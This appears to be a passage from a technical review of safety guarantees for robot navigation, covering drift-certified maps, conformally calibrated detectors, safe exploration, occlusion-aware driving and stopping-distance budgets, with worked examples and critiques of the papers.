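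### Shrinking free space as the robot drifts

Agrawal and colleagues base a proof on this idea. They call a map correct if every point it marks as free is actually free when measured from the robot's present position. A correct map may still be badly distorted as a whole. For example, a robot whose position estimate has drifted by five metres since the start can still have a correct map if it places nearby obstacles correctly relative to the robot.

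Drift can spoil such a map at two moments:

- While the software builds the map, it enters each obstacle at a position computed from the estimated pose. If the pose is wrong, it marks the wrong cell as occupied. It also marks the line of sight up to that cell as free, and this line may run through the real obstacle.
- When the filter queries the map, the software uses the current pose estimate to find the right cell. If the robot has drifted since it mapped that area, the software looks up the wrong cell, even if the entry was accurate at the time.

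Agrawal and colleagues shrink the free space by the accumulated error. Space that they can no longer certify as free becomes unknown, and the software deletes it from memory. The camera can add it again when that space next comes into view. If they enlarged the obstacles instead, the obstacles could only grow, and might eventually fill the map.

The amount of shrinkage depends on the error in the robot's estimated motion from one camera frame to the next. Let Σ be the covariance of this error and let J describe how the error displaces a point p of the map. The method assumes that the displaced point lies in an ellipsoid with the matrix

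Σₚ = κJΣJᵀ,

where a larger κ makes the method more cautious. If the map stores the distance d(p) from each point to the nearest obstacle, the rule for each new frame is

dₖ₊₁(p) = dₖ(p) − √λ_max(Σₚ).

The square root is the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid, so it is the furthest p can have moved. Distance to an obstacle changes by at most one metre per metre of movement. If dₖ doesn't overstate any distance, dₖ₊₁ doesn't either, and the proof continues by induction over the frames.

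Other maps store free space as a union of polytopes, which are convex blocks with flat faces. Here the method moves each face i inwards by

ρᵢ = max_j √(aᵢᵀ Σᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to the face and Σᵢⱼ is the ellipsoid's matrix at corner j. An obstacle might touch the face at any point, but the possible displacement is always greatest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. Only movement perpendicular to the face counts, which makes this rule less wasteful than the one for distances.

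The shrinkage adds up quickly. Suppose each frame adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 mm along each axis and 0.001 radians about each axis, κ = 3, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. At a point 3 m from the robot, the distance rule subtracts 5.5 mm per frame, or 16 cm per second. A place with a metre of clearance drops out of the map after about six seconds unless the camera sees it again. The rule allows for errors that all push the same way. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and the displacement after one second would have a standard deviation of only 1.7 cm.

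This caution also compensates for an error in the paper's probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues state that κ = 2 covers 97% of errors in three dimensions, but by their formula it covers 43%, and 97% would require κ ≈ 9. The assumption behind the proof would therefore fail in more than half of frames. If the errors are independent, however, the total shrinkage along any one direction exceeds four standard deviations of the drift after only ten frames.

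### What the certified maps lose

The researchers tested both rules on Replica, which contains detailed digital models of real rooms. A simulated camera took 2,000 frames in each of eight rooms while its estimated path drifted by 1–3%. They compared the certified maps with ordinary maps and with maps that followed a simple forgetting rule. The table gives the range of results across the eight rooms.

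| Map | Obstacle points inside free space | Deepest error | Free volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes, ordinary | 7–19% | 85–191 mm | 18–63 m³ |
| Polytopes, last two seconds only | 0.02–0.9% | 9–22 mm | 4–16 m³ |
| Polytopes, certified | under 0.005% | under 2 mm | 3–13 m³ |
| Distances, ordinary | 35–62% | 407–991 mm | 23–111 m³ |
| Distances, within 3 m only | 5–34% | 312–564 mm | 23–52 m³ |
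| Distances, certified | 0.01–2.4% | 66–141 mm | 4–32 m³ |

(The paper assigns these runs to the lower of two noise levels, but a further table lists the same distance results for one office under the higher level. The second label is more plausible for the distance maps, because with the first the ordinary map would get worse as the pose estimate improved.)

Certification removed 80–95% of the volume marked as free in the polytope maps and 70–95% in the distance maps. Some of the removed volume was not actually free. Agrawal and colleagues give the true free volume for one office, about 42 m³. The ordinary distance map marked 46 m³ of that office as free, and the certified one marked 11 m³. The remaining errors in the certified distance maps were mostly near thin objects such as table legs and leaves, where the researchers suspect faults in the Replica data.

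The forgetting rule for polytopes, which deletes everything older than two seconds, removed most of the errors and left somewhat more free space than certification did. But two seconds happened to suit this camera and this amount of drift, whereas the certified map adjusts to the odometry's estimated uncertainty. A poorly chosen limit can leave most of the errors in place. In one office, the 3 m rule for distance maps reduced them only from 35.3% to 34.4%.

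Another test of the distance rule used a rover. An operator steered it through a narrow tunnel, explored the corridors beyond and then reversed back through the tunnel, seeing only the forward camera's image and the map. The camera faced away from the tunnel on the way back, so the rover had to rely on what it had mapped earlier. A safety filter simulated each command half a second ahead and stopped the rover if the command would take it out of the map's free space. With the ordinary map, the rover hit an obstacle while the map showed the rover in the middle of the tunnel. With the certified map, the free space behind the rover had shrunk by the time it returned. The filter stopped the rover 15 cm before the obstacle, so it did not get back through the tunnel.

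A weak point in the rover's certificate is its estimate of the error between successive frames. The method needs this error, but the researchers know of no odometry software that reports it, so they derived it from the total pose error by assuming a correlation of 0.99 between one frame and the next. In one dimension, this makes the error per frame 14% of the total error. If the true correlation were 0.98, the error per frame would be 20% of the total, and the map would shrink too slowly.

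The method also assumes that the camera detects every obstacle in its field of view. The proof therefore covers drift, but not obstacles the camera misses, such as glass.

### Calibrating a detector on whole rooms

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) address missed detections in *Perceive With Confidence*. They use a ready-made neural network to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects, then enlarge every box by a fixed amount determined by conformal prediction.

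The calibration works as follows:

1. Create 400 simulated rooms, each 8 × 8 m, with one to five chairs in random places.
2. In each room, run the detector from 2,000 robot positions.
3. Find the smallest enlargement q for which the boxes cover every visible chair from all 2,000 positions. This is the room's score.
4. Sort the 400 scores and choose a threshold that few of them exceed.

Dixit and colleagues wanted the detector to be right in at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence that the calibration rooms were not misleadingly easy. About 60 of the 400 scores would exceed a plain 85% threshold. The confidence requirement raises the threshold so that only about 43 do. The resulting enlargement was 0.75 m on every side.

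The worst position in each room determines its score because the detector influences where the robot goes. Suppose the designer calibrates the detector along the paths that a robot takes with the original boxes. With the enlarged boxes the robot takes different paths, sees the chairs from different angles, and may meet errors that the calibration never sampled. A bound that holds from every position is valid for any path. (Strictly, it holds only for the 2,000 positions in the calibration, which the simulated planner also used.)

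The running union is therefore also correct in at least 85% of rooms, because every estimate of the free space in those rooms is correct. This lets the robot recover much of the free space that the large boxes cover, since free space seen from one side stays in the union when the view changes. In the remaining rooms, the union preserves the error. Dixit and colleagues combine the detector with a planner that avoids inevitable collision states, and prove that the robot collides in at most 15% of new rooms. This guarantee covers whole runs, unlike the pointwise guarantees of the belief filters.

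For comparison, the researchers calibrated a second version on the average over positions instead of the worst position, which gave an enlargement of only 5 cm. In 100 new simulated rooms, this version marked part of a chair as free space in 54% of runs, and the robot collided in 14%. When they changed one setting of the planner, misdetections rose to 64% of runs and collisions fell to 2%. With the fully calibrated detector, misdetections occurred in 0% of runs with the first setting and 2% with the second, and the robot never collided.

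They then tested both versions on a four-legged Unitree Go1 in 30 real arrangements of chairs. The robot stayed safe in 90% of runs with the full calibration, but collided in half of them with the average calibration. Three failures in 30 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%, so the result is encouraging but does not confirm the 15% limit. The theorem also does not strictly apply to this test, because it requires new rooms to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The calibration rooms contained one to five chairs, while the real ones contained four to eight.

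The enlargement leaves the robot little room to move in tight spaces. A 1.8 m gap between chairs shrank to about 0.4 m of free space. Training the detector further on similar rooms can reduce the enlargement, but rooms used for training can't also be used for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the enlargement was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. With 300 rooms for training and only 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%.

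Enlargement also works only on boxes that the detector has already drawn. If the detector misses a chair completely, a neighbouring box must be stretched to cover it, which makes that room's score very large. A few such rooms fit within the permitted 15%, but under a stricter target they would determine the threshold. A stricter target would also require more rooms, with at least 4,603 needed to guarantee 99.9% of rooms with the same confidence.

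Road vehicles would need far more than that. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error would cause a crash. They conclude that the error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵ to achieve a million hours between collisions on German motorways. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, add that a crash usually takes a sequence of errors over several frames. For example, a car waiting to turn left may miss an oncoming vehicle in one frame without consequence, but it may crash if it misses the vehicle in every frame until it turns.

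### Margins for fog, and for single cells

Later methods try to avoid one large margin for all conditions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *KEPT*, calibrate a quadrotor's map for tunnels filled with smoke or fog. They divide the viewing conditions into four classes according to how many of the expected laser returns are missing. For each class, they measure by how much the map overstates the distance to the wall and choose a margin λ that covers 90% of these errors. The planner must stay out of every cell whose mapped distance is at most the vehicle's radius plus λ. It must also be able to stop in time:

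d − m − v²/(2a) ≥ 0,

where d is the distance to the forbidden region, v the speed towards it and m a margin for imperfect path tracking. This is the braking formula again, with an uncertain map in place of a known wall. When the margins close off a passage, some earlier methods lower the confidence level until a route appears. *KEPT* never does.

But its 90% guarantee applies to single cells, not to whole rooms or flights. To keep the total risk of map errors at 10% over a flight with 1,000 checks, the simplest approach would be to limit the risk at each check to 0.01%. That requires at least 9,999 calibration cells in every class, and because neighbouring cells tend to have the same error, they provide less information than the same number of independent cells. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that tries to restore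 coverage by combining the maps of several robots when correlated data push each robot's coverage below the target.

Conformal margins have also been applied to other kinds of map. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges ellipsoids around obstacles and passes them to a safety controller. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) calibrates maps that record the kind of object in each place. *CoSMO* (2026) calibrates such maps while the robot discovers new kinds of obstacle. A baseline that used only geometry had a collision rate of 25.5%. Recognising objects with a vision-language model reduced it to 13.1%, and adding calibration reduced it to 9.8%. Enlarging all obstacles by the same worst-case amount prevented more collisions, but the robot completed far fewer tasks.

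### How many looks are enough

If errors vary from one reading to the next, the robot can also look again before it moves. Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, work out how much evidence it needs. Each reading Z of a map cell averages +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The robot adds up the evidence

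E = Σ 2Z/σ²

and marks the cell as free once E falls to −log(N/δ), where N is the number of cells in the map and δ the acceptable risk for the whole run.

For an occupied cell, the average of e⁻ᴱ stays at 1 however many readings the robot takes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that e⁻ᴱ ever reaches N/δ is then at most δ/N. Summing over all N cells gives a probability of at most δ that the map ever marks any obstacle as free. The robot can therefore keep a running union of the cells marked free without the risk exceeding δ, and can stop taking readings as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

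On a map of 512 × 512 cells with δ = 5%, the threshold is about −15.5. A free cell reaches it after roughly three readings if σ = 0.6 and eleven if σ = 1.2. In 324 simulated missions, the robot always reached its goal without a collision. It took 123 scans on average, compared with 224 for a robot that scanned four times at every position.

The proof assumes that the robot knows its pose exactly and that the noise is independent between readings. When Korchi and Waga instead gave each cell a persistent bias, the robot completed none of 54 missions. Glass causes this kind of bias, and if it makes an occupied cell look free, more readings strengthen the wrong conclusion.

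Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, use the same inequality for hazards that a vision-language model has to recognise, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. Let r be the distance to the nearest hazard that the robot has not yet detected. They track the quantity

c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. It reaches c/ℓ when the robot enters the hazard. If the robot takes enough looks to keep the expected value at or below (δ − γ)c/ℓ, the probability of ever entering an undetected hazard is at most δ − γ. The remaining γ is for surroundings in which the model's detection rate is worse than assumed, so the total risk over the whole run is at most δ.

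The researchers report a certificate for 90% of runs. Their model recognised 85% of hazards in a test set, but they assume 75% in their calculation to be cautious. At 0.35 m/s, the robot has time for three looks while it covers 4 m. If the looks are independent, all three fail in only 1.6% of cases. But a model that misses a sign once may miss it every time, and the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee then drops to 75%. They say they reserve a third of the permitted risk for surroundings where this happens, yet their calculation sets γ, the allowance for such surroundings, to zero. The calculation also counts looks from 2.7 and 1.3 m, although their software discards measurements from closer than 3 m. In simulation, the robot behaved correctly in 93% of the tasks that led towards a hazard. A real robot did so in 87% of only 15 runs.

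### Connecting a certified map to a reachability filter

No published work appears to have combined any of these maps with an HJ filter. The rover's filter only simulates each command half a second ahead, Dixit and colleagues use a planner, and Ravichandran and colleagues use a CBF.

The calibrated detector would be the easiest to connect to the filter. Its free space never shrinks, as the 2019 induction requires, and is correct in at least 85% of new rooms. The filter's proof would hold in those rooms, so the whole robot would have the same 85% guarantee. However, both the detector's guarantee and the filter's proof assume that the robot knows its pose exactly.

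The certified distance map removes this assumption for the robot's position. Its distances could serve directly as the failure function l. They are never greater than the true distance, so the resulting V would not overstate safety. They also allow for error in the robot's position, but error in its speed would still need a separate margin.

Because l now falls with every frame, V_old may be too high, and the warm start loses its guarantee. For a robot with three state variables, a solver as fast as Weekly and Bayen's could start from scratch each time. It would take less computation to keep the old solution and have the filter intervene at V = c instead of zero, where c is the most that l can have fallen anywhere since that solution. V is the smallest l along a run, so it has also fallen by at most c. With a loss of 16 cm per second, a two-second-old solution would make the braking robot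 brake at 2.33 m instead of 2 m. If the camera does not see the area again, c keeps growing and can strand even a robot that is standing still.

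## Moving to gather information without losing safety

A stranded robot can often free itself by looking in the right place, but a least-restrictive filter points it there only by chance, as happened at the doorway in the simulation by Bajcsy and colleagues. Suppose a cupboard stands between a wheeled robot and its goal, and the planner keeps steering it straight towards the goal. The filter stops the robot in front of the cupboard, where the camera shows nothing new. From one metre further left, the camera would show a gap beside the cupboard and clear floor beyond it.

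The designer can make the robot gather information by changing either the planner or the safety calculation. If the planner handles exploration, the filter can still reject commands without using any information about the task. If the safety calculation accounts for future observations, the filter becomes more complicated but may permit more commands.

In both cases, the robot needs a known way back or a place where it can safely stop before it makes each exploratory move. Otherwise it may crash, like the simulated aircraft that flew into a narrow dead end.

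### Keeping a route home

Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018) distinguish safety from liveness in *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*. A safe robot stays in known free space. A robot is live if it can still reach the goal by exploring, provided it could have done so from its starting point. The aircraft of Schouwenaars and colleagues was safe but no longer live when it circled in a wider dead end.

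The planner of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues preserves both by using only viable states. A state is viable if the planner already knows a safe path from it to the goal or back to the starting point, called home. While the robot moves, the planner builds a graph of such states:

1. Pick a random state in known free space and look for a safe path to it from the states already in the graph.
2. Look for a safe path from the new state to one that is known to be viable.
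3. Send the robot through a viable state it has not yet visited, on a path that ends in a loop through home.

If the planner finds nothing new, the robot can stay on its current loop, which remains safe because free space never disappears in a static world. Each trip may reveal more free space. The researchers prove that, with unlimited time, the robot finds the goal with probability 1 if it can reach the goal through states that are viable when it enters them.

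This condition excludes some goals the robot could reach. If the only route is a tunnel too narrow to turn around in, and the robot cannot see through to the goal from the entrance, the robot never goes in. The theorem also sets no time limit, and it assumes the sensor classifies everything in view correctly.

The researchers tested the planner in one simulated environment. A quadrotor followed paths planned for a simpler vehicle with constant speed, and an HJ calculation bounded how far the quadrotor could stray from them. The goal was straight ahead, and so was a narrow dead end just beyond the sensor's range. The planner started with tight loops near home and eventually found a way around the dead end.

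A robot that can stop and retrace its path meets the return condition with almost no extra effort, because that path is a route home. In a static world, such a robot can use a filter that only rejects unsafe actions, as long as its planner explores.

### Certainly safe and possibly safe

To put a limit on the exploration time, a designer has to assume something about the unseen space. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, assume that it varies smoothly. They describe safety by an unknown function q(x) that must never be negative, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The robot can measure q only at its current state, and the measurements are noisy. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, converts them into a lower bound q⁻(x) and an upper bound q⁺(x) for every state. The two bounds define two sets:

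- The pessimistic safe set contains the states with q⁻(x) ≥ 0, which are safe with high probability.
- The optimistic safe set contains the states with q⁺(x) ≥ 0, which the measurements have not ruled out.

Suppose a robot measures a clearance of 1 m, with an error of at most 0.2 m. Clearance changes by at most one metre per metre of movement, so every position within 0.8 m is certainly free and belongs to the pessimistic set. A position 2 m away may or may not be free, so it belongs only to the optimistic set. The robot can enlarge the pessimistic set by driving to the edge of the 0.8 m circle and measuring again.

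The return condition restricts where it may go to measure. Each trip must start in a known safe set, stay in the pessimistic set throughout, and end in the known safe set within T seconds. The robot looks for a state on such a trip where

q⁺(x) − q⁻(x) ≥ ε,

takes a measurement there and updates the bounds. It stops when no such state is left. The constant ε is the accuracy the designer wants.

The number of measurements is limited because each one is taken where the uncertainty is still at least ε, and therefore supplies a minimum amount of information about q. The largest possible number, n*, is the largest n that satisfies

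n/(βₙγₙ) ≤ C/ε².

Here γₙ is the most information that n measurements can provide, βₙ sets the width of the confidence bounds, and C depends on the noise. Halving ε at least quadruples this limit. If the robot needs up to T_c seconds to reach the start of each trip, exploration takes at most n*(T + T_c) seconds. For 200 measurements, with T = 30 s and T_c = 10 s, that is about 2.2 hours.

The theorem gives a trajectory-level guarantee. With probability at least 1 − p, where the designer chooses p, the robot never violates the constraint, and after at most n* measurements it has enough information to visit every state that it could visit and return from while keeping q ≥ ε.

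When exploration ends, the pessimistic set the robot can visit contains every state it could reach by a route on which q⁺ ≥ ε everywhere. To prove this, suppose such a route led to a state outside the set. The route would cross the edge of the set, where q⁻ = 0. The bounds there would be at least ε apart, so the robot would still have had to measure at that point, and exploration could not have ended.

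Prajapat and colleagues rely on these assumptions:

- The function q is smooth in the way the Gaussian process assumes, with a known limit on its variation. The quantity βₙγₙ grows more slowly than n, as it does for common models.
- The robot starts in a known safe set, where it can remain indefinitely and move between any two points within T_c seconds. A single resting state is enough.
- The region it can visit and return from has no degenerate parts, such as two areas joined at a single point.
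- The robot can approach the edge of the pessimistic set and still return.

They illustrate the last assumption with a pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise. To find out where an unsafe angle begins, the pendulum would have to move close to it, but then it could not turn back. Cars, wheeled robots and drones generally meet the assumption. The method also requires an exact model of the robot's motion, with no disturbance.

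The researchers simulated a wheeled robot with five state variables 40 times for each of three versions of the method. Every version explored the whole region it could safely visit, without a violation. The robot finished sooner when it planned its next measurement immediately instead of first returning to the safe set. The simulations used a fixed β of 3 instead of the value from the proof, so they don't test the stated probability.

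A robot with a goal does not need to explore everything. If it just moves to the best state in the pessimistic set, it can stall like the robot at the cupboard. The goal-directed version instead picks the best state in the optimistic set and measures as close to it as the return condition allows. If the measurements rule that state out, it picks another. It stops when a state in the pessimistic set is at least as good as every state left in the optimistic set.

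### When the robot's own motion is uncertain

A rover on sand may skid off its planned return path. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the return condition to random motion on a grid of states. A state must be safe, and the robot must be able to return from it to the known safe set with probability 1 and no chance of entering an unsafe state. Every state where the robot might land on the way there must pass the same tests.

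Suppose a rover has to climb back out of a sandy hollow, and each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding and otherwise leaves it where it was. It has a 2.8% chance of still being there after ten attempts, but it gets out eventually, so the method lets the rover enter the hollow. The method would exclude the hollow if one attempt in a thousand could send the rover sliding into a pit and there were no other way out of the hollow.

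Shinde and colleagues assume that the robot knows its state and the probabilities of its movements. Their version for continuous states drops the return condition because the sets it requires are too hard to track. The robot still checks that the states it may enter are safe, but it can end up somewhere from which it cannot continue, so the method no longer guarantees that it can complete its task.

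Other researchers let the robot explore its own dynamics. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states respond similarly to the same action. For example, if the outcome changes by at most 1.2 m per metre of difference in the starting state, then repeating a tested action from 10 cm away leads to a state within 12 cm of the tested outcome. The robot may take an action only if it has a guaranteed way back from every outcome within such limits.

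*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) addresses problems such as moving a payload of unknown mass. The robot first gathers data safely, then heads for the goal once it finds a path that is safe for every model still consistent with the data. The method guarantees with high probability that the robot meets all constraints throughout, even if the goal turns out to be unreachable.

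### Seeing past a truck

Hidden objects that move create a further problem. A common approach in automated driving is to compute a hidden car's forward reachable set, which is everywhere the car could be at each future moment, and keep the planned path out of it. With a speed limit of 20 m/s, a car just out of view could be 150 m closer after 7.5 seconds, so a 7.5-second plan for overtaking a truck will rarely pass this test. But the test assumes that the robot's sensors will show nothing new during that time.

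*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) removes this assumption and treats the hidden car as an adversary in a two-phase game. While the adversary is hidden, the robot's car (the ego car) has to commit to a trajectory, and the adversary may choose the worst starting point and route. Once the ego car's sensors detect the adversary, an ordinary reachability game begins, in which the ego car can respond to the adversary's every movement.

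Two sets determine whether a trajectory is safe:

- The forward hidden set H(t) contains every state the adversary could have reached by time t without being seen.
- The danger zone D(t) contains every state of the adversary from which the ego car could no longer escape, even if it now saw the adversary.

Zhang and Fisac prove that the ego car can guarantee safety if and only if it has a trajectory, clear of all other obstacles, for which

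H(t) ∩ D(t) = ∅ at every time t.

Suppose the braking robot is approaching a side passage at 2 m/s and has to decide 2 m before the crossing whether to stop. If it continues, it needs 1.5 s to cover those 2 m and clear the 1 m wide crossing. A cart moving at up to 3 m/s could travel 4.5 m in that time, so the danger zone is the last 4.5 m of the passage. If the robot will be able to see 5 m into the passage from the decision point, no hidden cart can be in the danger zone. A planner can therefore include the crossing in its plan while the robot is still 8 m away and cannot see into the passage. If a shelf will limit the view to 4 m, a hidden cart could be in the danger zone, so the robot has to slow down or approach differently.

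The safe set therefore depends on what the ego car will be able to see, and moving can improve its view. Suppose its camera is 1 m to the right of the truck's left edge, and the middle of the oncoming lane is 2 m to the left of that edge. From 10 m behind the truck, the camera covers the middle of the lane up to 20 m beyond the truck's rear, and from 20 m behind, it covers up to 40 m beyond the rear.

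In the driving simulator CARLA, the ego car slowed down behind the truck in this way, although its planner had no reward for gathering information. It did so because the planner predicted how the view would change, and dropping back made overtaking possible within the planning horizon. The car then moved into the oncoming lane while making sure it could still return behind the truck, and overtook once it could see enough. When an oncoming car appeared earlier, it pulled back in. A baseline that avoided the full forward reachable set stayed behind the truck.

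At a junction partly hidden by parked trucks, the baseline always stopped and did not cross. With the new method, the ego car crossed at once in one scenario, and in another it crossed after giving way to a car that appeared. These are single scripted scenarios, so they show how the behaviour differs but don't provide a collision rate.

The guarantee assumes perfect perception. It treats only one hidden agent as an adversary that the ego car can respond to later, and the planner has to avoid the full forward reachable sets of any others. The ego car also needs a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. In the simulations, a car stopped in its own lane counts as safe, so the method does not address the collisions with a stopped robot that Bouraine and colleagues could not rule out.

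### An opponent who hides its intentions

The robot may also be uncertain about what a person in full view is able or likely to do. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, while the Segway can move at up to 8 m/s but only in one direction.

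Their value function depends on the physical state x and on the belief b, which gives the probability of each type. Without the terms for reaching the destination and for noise, it satisfies

V(x, b) = min{ l(x), max_u min_{a ∈ A(x,b)} V(x′, b′) }.

Here u is the car's control, a is the other person's action, and x′ and b′ are the next state and belief. The game thus includes how the car's belief will change. The filter for the beacon-guided Dubins car also accounted for future uncertainty, but that uncertainty was about the car's own position.

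The set A(x, b) contains only the actions of types to which the car currently assigns a probability of at least ε. The car therefore guards against moves unique to Segway riders only if it already assigns that type a probability of at least ε. If ε is zero, the car guards against every type at all times. A type that drops below ε is included again if its probability rises back to ε.

The opponent in this game may act deceptively to keep the car uncertain, while the car may move to force the opponent to reveal its type. In one simulation, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car steered left, and the person responded by moving in a direction that a Segway could not, which showed that the person was a pedestrian. The pedestrian could not get back in time, and the car passed in front.

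Hu and colleagues solved a version with five variables on a grid and ran 1,000 trials. The full method had no failures and took 4.7 seconds on average. A policy that guarded against every type also had no failures, but took 6.3 seconds. A policy that ignored types with probability below ε, without planning for changes in belief, failed in 3.1% of trials, so accounting for future information made the car safer as well as faster.

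The full method failed in 3.3% of trials when the person also took actions of types with probabilities as low as 5%, below the 20% threshold. The fully cautious policy still had no failures.

With 18 variables, the researchers had to use reinforcement learning and could no longer guarantee safety. Against a deceptive opponent that respected the threshold, 5.7% of trials failed. When the opponent ignored the threshold, 36.4% failed, compared with 8.1% for the cautious policy. But the cautious policy left its task unfinished in over 80% of trials against either opponent.

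### When to switch on the headlights

A robot can sometimes improve its information without moving anywhere risky. Lin and colleagues tested RoVer-CoRe on a lunar rover that drives through the night at 1 m/s. While its headlights are off, the bounds on its position and heading errors grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction and 0.02 rad per second, respectively. After five seconds, the rover's position may be wrong by half a metre each way and its heading by 5.7°. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

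The researchers calculate how long the rover can wait:

1. Compute the backward reachable tube of the rover and its fixed controller with no estimation error. With its lights on, the rover is safe anywhere outside this tube.
2. Treat the tube as a new failure set.
3. For each starting state, compute the earliest time at which the growing error could cause the rover to enter the tube. The headlights must come on before then.

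If the controller keeps the estimated position exactly on a path 0.3 m from the edge of the tube, and only the sideways position error matters, the rover can drive in the dark for three seconds. On open ground it can wait longer before turning on its lights. The second step prevents it from waiting until it is about to hit a rock, when the lights would show its position correctly but too late for the controller to avoid the collision.

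In simulation, the policy kept the rover safe when it started from states that had led to collisions without lights. A neural network trained to imitate the original controller needed the lights slightly earlier, because it was less robust to errors.

The reset to zero is optimistic. Headlights give a camera better images, but they don't remove drift that has already built up unless the rover can recognise landmarks. If an error of 0.1 m remained after each reset, the three seconds in the example would fall to two.

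### Safety, progress and the price of each

| Method | What is unknown | What the method assumes about it | Guarantee of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | Fixed obstacles | Perfect sensing within view | Finds the goal eventually, if the robot can keep a route home |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A fixed safety constraint | Smoothness and a known bound | Explores everything it safely can in a limited time |
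| Shinde and colleagues, grid version | A fixed safety constraint and the outcome of each step | Smoothness and known probabilities | Can always return and continue |
| Zhang and Fisac | A hidden moving agent | Limits on its motion | None |
| Hu and colleagues | The type of a visible agent | No action from a type considered too unlikely | Reaches the goal from any state in the computed set |
| Lin and colleagues, rover | The rover's own pose | A known rate of error growth | None |

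The three exploration methods guarantee progress because what they explore doesn't change, so what the robot learns stays true. An empty road, however, may not stay empty, so Zhang and Fisac guarantee only that the ego car can avoid a collision, even if it has to wait behind the truck indefinitely.

A filter that only vetoes actions is best justified for a slow robot among fixed obstacles, because a planner can safely gather the information. In traffic, a filter that ignores future observations has to forbid manoeuvres that are safe.

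A filter that relies on future information can also predict that information wrongly. In Zhang and Fisac's method, such an error only delays the car. The car checks every step against what it currently sees, and if the view is worse than predicted, it carries out the evasive manoeuvre that the previous check guaranteed. The car in the *Deception Game* has no such protection, because the threshold on beliefs is part of the safety calculation. If the other person does something the car considered too unlikely, the car may no longer have the room it needs to respond.

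## Whether the separate guarantees still hold together

A robot can also lose the room it needs to stop when nothing around it moves. Suppose the braking robot is travelling at 2 m/s, 2.1 m from the edge of the free space that its map certifies. It needs 2 m to stop, so V is 0.1 m and the filter allows the planner's command. If odometry drift then removes 0.2 m from the certified space, V drops to −0.1 m and the robot can no longer stop before the edge. The map and the value function are both correct according to their own proofs, but the filter's proof assumes that free space never shrinks, while the map's proof requires it to shrink when odometry drifts.

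### Reserving room for a shrinking map

Let the edge move towards the robot at a rate of at most r. Braking takes v/a seconds, and in that time the edge comes r·v/a closer. To stop inside it, the robot needs a distance of

v²/(2a) + r·v/a.

At 2 m/s, this is 2.10 m if r is 0.05 m/s, and 2.32 m if r is 0.16 m/s, the rate calculated earlier for a point 3 m away. The reserve is added to the margin for an outdated value function, which covers only what the map has lost since the last solution.

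The edge of the certified free space keeps moving inward after the robot has stopped, so any reserve eventually runs out. The rover filter of Agrawal and colleagues then blocks driving but still lets the rover turn on the spot, so that it can certify the space again with its camera. The certified space can remain large despite the shrinkage. In a room of about 40 × 20 m, it still extended about 12 m from the rover, and at times 18 m, although the mapping software used depth readings only up to 8 m.

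A stop planned in advance needs less room. If the robot confirms at 2.1 m that it can drive on for 0.05 s and then brake, it can carry out that stop whatever the next map shows, because braking in a straight line doesn't use the map. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the planner chooses its route on the ordinary map but must always have a backup stop inside the certified map. A swerve is harder to plan this way because the robot has to track how far it has moved during the manoeuvre.

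Ravichandran and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming in their proof that no update suddenly marks the robot's current position as unsafe. That assumption is enough for a robot that can stop instantly. The braking robot at 1.9 m is still in free space but cannot stop in time, so a proof for it would need the stronger assumption that no update makes V negative.

### One braking budget

Estimation error also increases the distance the robot needs to stop safely. With the earlier limits of 0.3 m on the position error and 0.2 m/s on the speed error, a robot that estimates its speed as 2 m/s may be moving at 2.2 m/s. It then takes 2.2 seconds to brake, during which the edge moves 0.11 m.

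| Item | Distance |
|---|---|
| Braking from 2.2 m/s | 2.42 m |
| Position error | 0.30 m |
| Shrinking map, at 0.05 m/s | 0.11 m |
| Total | 2.83 m |

If the sensor reaches 3 m, this leaves 0.17 m, which the robot covers in less than 0.08 s. The sensor, mapping software and filter must all respond within that time. A learned value function with the 0.49 m margin of Lin, Peng and Bansal would bring the total to 3.32 m, which is more than the sensor's range, so the robot would have to slow to about 1.85 m/s.

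An engineer can add these distances because each one is a hard limit. If all the limits hold, the robot stops in time, no matter how long the run lasts or how the errors are related.

But the sum may count drift twice, because the map of Agrawal and colleagues already allows for drift since the robot saw the wall. If the robot gets its distance to the wall from this map and the 0.30 m is entirely drift, the engineer can drop the 0.30 m, and the total falls to 2.53 m. Any part of the 0.30 m that has another cause, such as a badly aligned camera, has to stay in the sum.

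### Adding failure probabilities

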